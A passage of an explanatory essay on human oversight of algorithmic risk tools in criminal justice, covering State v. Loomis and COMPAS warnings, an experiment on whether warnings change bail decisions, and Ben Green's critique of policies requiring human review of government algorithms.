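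Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score violated his right to due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim in *State v. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). He could not see how the tool weighed his answers, because the company that makes COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, but he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report. He also objected that the score described a group, not him. The court answered that a judge considers the score along with other factors and should use discretion in assessing it for each defendant. Finally, Loomis objected to the tool's use of gender, but the court accepted it because it made the predictions more accurate.

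The ruling did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the person could live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list the limits on its use. It should also warn the judge that:

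- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Agencies must constantly monitor risk tools and adjust them as populations change.
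- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update this list as new evidence appeared. All five warnings were reasonable in 2016, but a judge would struggle to act on them. For example, a judge might read that the tool may overstate minority defendants' risk, then see a high score for a Black defendant. The judge would be ignoring the warning by accepting the score, but the law forbids discounting it because of the defendant's race.

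The limits are also hard to apply. Bradley allows judges to consider a score when they divert low-risk people from prison. If two people would otherwise go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the score has contributed to the other's imprisonment.

Two other justices raised similar problems in separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack thought readers might miss the difference between considering a score, which the court allowed, and relying on it, which in her view would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that the court had refused the company's offer to file a brief explaining it. A trial judge who receives a page of warnings is unlikely to understand the tool any better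 than the justices did.

### Do the warnings change decisions?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested Wisconsin's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 past cases to 878 American laypeople with jury experience. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the likelihood of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail, usually both before and after seeing the machine's prediction.

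The warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. An estimate can change without crossing the point at which a person would decide differently. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%.

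The researchers then varied the experiment to see whether a different version of the warnings would work:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain warnings, plus information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially the same |
| No initial decision before seeing the prediction | No effect on bail decisions |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
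| Feedback and a reward for correct answers | A small effect, with weak statistical support |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the machine less, particularly when it was closer to the truth |

The last result is the most discouraging for the Wisconsin court. The stronger warnings made people more suspicious of the tool, but in the wrong cases, possibly because a standard warning is the same in every file and so doesn't help the reader identify which scores are wrong. A note that the score depends on an unconfirmed pending charge would be more useful, because the judge could ask about the charge.

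Judges may react differently from jurors. They have more evidence to set against a score, which could help them use the warnings, but they also see the same page repeatedly and may stop reading it. The experiment concerned bail, whereas the Wisconsin court wrote its warnings for sentencing. The experiment also didn't test the duty to give independent reasons, which might affect judges more than a warning does.

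### What do oversight policies regulate?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen described earlier, thinks the problem extends well beyond warnings. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green 2022), he examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American risk tool, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. He found the documents by searching, so his counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide.

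Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, including all ten that cover the American tools. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely.

These policies regulate different steps between the score and the decision. The examples below rely on Green's descriptions, apart from the two court rulings:

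| Policy | Requirement | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions | The presence of a human |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | A human makes the final decision when the likely impact is high | The presence of a human |
| Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition | "Meaningful" human review of high-impact decisions, by people able to override the system | The presence of a human and the power to override |
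| Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner, 2020 | Reviewers can override the system, understand it and weigh other evidence | The power to override and, less directly, what reviewers know and see |
| *Malenchik* | The score may not set the total sentence, and judges decide what weight it deserves | Permitted uses |
| *Loomis* | Written warnings, limits on use and independent reasons | The text beside the score and permitted uses |

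A rule that only requires a human to make the decision would change little in American courts, where a judge or officer already makes nearly all of them. An agency could also comply by having an employee approve every result without reading it. The requirement would mainly threaten binding rules like Kentucky's automatic release and Louisiana's bar on parole. A simple ban on automated decisions would treat these two rules the same, even though Kentucky's got people out of jail sooner and Louisiana's denies prisoners a hearing.

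Twelve of the policies give people a right to human review after an automated decision. This puts the burden on the person harmed, who has to know about the right and then wait for an answer. Someone who loses a job after three days in jail gains little from winning a review in the second week.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act was more ambitious, requiring human overseers to understand a high-risk system, be able to override it and avoid depending on it too much. The act has since become law, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, there will be little evidence of how agencies comply.

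### Can people do what these policies ask?

Green argues that most research suggests legal duties of human oversight can't work. People often accept a machine's wrong advice, and in some studies they did so even after training and explicit instructions to check it. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. People also reject good advice, as American judges do when they detain defendants whom a tool recommends releasing. Explaining a tool's predictions doesn't reliably help, and it sometimes makes people trust a wrong prediction more.

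He also gives a more general reason to expect failure. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is sound can be harder than making one, especially if the method is secret.

The studies of federal probation officers and mid-Atlantic bail judges support much of this. But the Dane County judge avoided some of the unnecessary cash bail that the PSA recommended, and call workers at the child-protection hotline resisted some of the wrong scores they were shown. Green mentions the hotline but gives it little weight.

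His argument also mixes two comparisons that a court should keep separate. The participants in his experiments with Chen failed as quality control for the model, but seeing its estimates still improved their predictions. A court that has ruled out automated decisions needs to know whether judges decide better with the tool than without it, and it can't tell this from poor overrides. Poor overrides matter much more if the agency defends a doubtful tool by arguing that judges will catch its errors.

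### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Agencies do make that case. The department that runs the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, claimed the tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust a tool without a human to correct it should improve the tool or stop using it, and that such assurances let agencies avoid this more basic choice.

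He finds the same evasion in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court wanted COMPAS to improve sentencing, which it can do only by changing some sentences, but the court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. These positions can be consistent, since a score may confirm a judge's view in one case and change it in another. But the ruling makes a sentence safest from appeal when the score made no difference, so judges have a reason to claim that it didn't.

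Oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The investigators had been careless, but the chief had chosen a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who choose such a system bear more responsibility than those who operate it.

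Judges in bail courts can also shift blame onto the tool. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that judges released more people partly because a recommendation shielded them from blame. If officials can blame the judge and the judge can blame the recommendation, a defendant may find that nobody accepts responsibility. A legal duty of oversight won't fix this unless it also identifies who is responsible for the cut-off, the data and the final order.

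### What can a human still contribute?

A hearing has value even if the judge predicts no better than the tool, because the defendant can explain the facts, offer an alternative and hear the reasons for the decision. Sentencing also involves blame and deterrence, which COMPAS was not designed to measure. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement and opposes simply removing people from them. He objects to treating a judge's presence as a reason to allow a bad tool, so the value of hearings is an argument against full automation more than against his position.

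Correcting data errors is a better reply, because checking a fact is much easier than checking a prediction. Loomis's COMPAS report recorded 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have spotted a mistake in those numbers without knowing any statistics, and his lawyer could have compared them with his record. But the safeguard works only if the defence receives the answers in time and somebody can correct the score before the judge decides. A law could require both quite easily, whereas telling a judge to exercise discretion doesn't ensure either.

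This safeguard is limited because a defendant can confirm that the form correctly lists 12 arrests without knowing whether the tool gives them too much weight. Only researchers with enough data can test the weighting, so the trade secrecy that the Wisconsin court tolerated is a bigger problem for researchers than for a lawyer checking one file.

Judges can also be held to account in ways that software can't. A defendant can appeal a judge's decision, and in many places voters can remove the judge. Loomis could appeal partly because the judge had explained the sentence in open court. But the outcome of the appeal depended heavily on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but people are often unaware of how a score affected them, and the appeal court had no good way to check. Reasons recorded before the judge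 sees the score would be more convincing evidence that the score didn't change the sentence.

### Testing the oversight before adopting the tool

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the person at the screen to the institution that chooses the tool. An agency would first have to publish a written case for using it. If the tool violated basic rights, the agency could not adopt it at all. Otherwise, its role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous testing has shown that the tool deserves trust:

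| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only human decisions, with the tool involved where research shows a benefit | Only human decisions |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool's decisions | Mainly or only human decisions, with the tool involved where research shows a benefit |

Officials can partly change how much discretion a decision needs. Bail seems to belong on the right of this table, since a judge has to weigh risk against liberty, but Kentucky's automatic release rule left judges little to weigh in the cases it covered.

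If people will use the tool, the agency would also have to show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in simulated cases. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test how people use a tool before adopting it.

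The main difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require. Simulated cases can show that judges misread a display, as they did in Yacoby and colleagues' study, but they poorly predict how many people a court will detain. Even the Dane County trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. If agencies had to prove a benefit before adopting a pretrial tool, few tools would qualify. Green would accept that and leave the decision to humans, but judges working without these tools also make mistakes that harm defendants and the public.

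A limited pilot would be a sensible compromise. A law could allow a few courts to use a tool for two years, after which permission would expire unless the agency had published the results. This would be slower than statewide adoption, but unlike a laboratory test, it would produce evidence about real judges. Albright could measure the effects of automatic release in Kentucky because counties adopted it on different dates.

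The last part of the proposal is public approval. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's approval before using surveillance technology, and to the American practice of publishing draft regulations for comment. Public review makes somebody answerable for the decision to use a tool, but it doesn't guarantee a good design. Public testimony helped shape the Pennsylvania sentencing tool that judges ignored, and Louisiana's elected legislature approved the state's parole rule.

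Approval would also need to cover later changes to a tool. US immigration authorities revised their tool repeatedly, so even if a legislature had approved the first version, officers would have ended up applying a very different policy.
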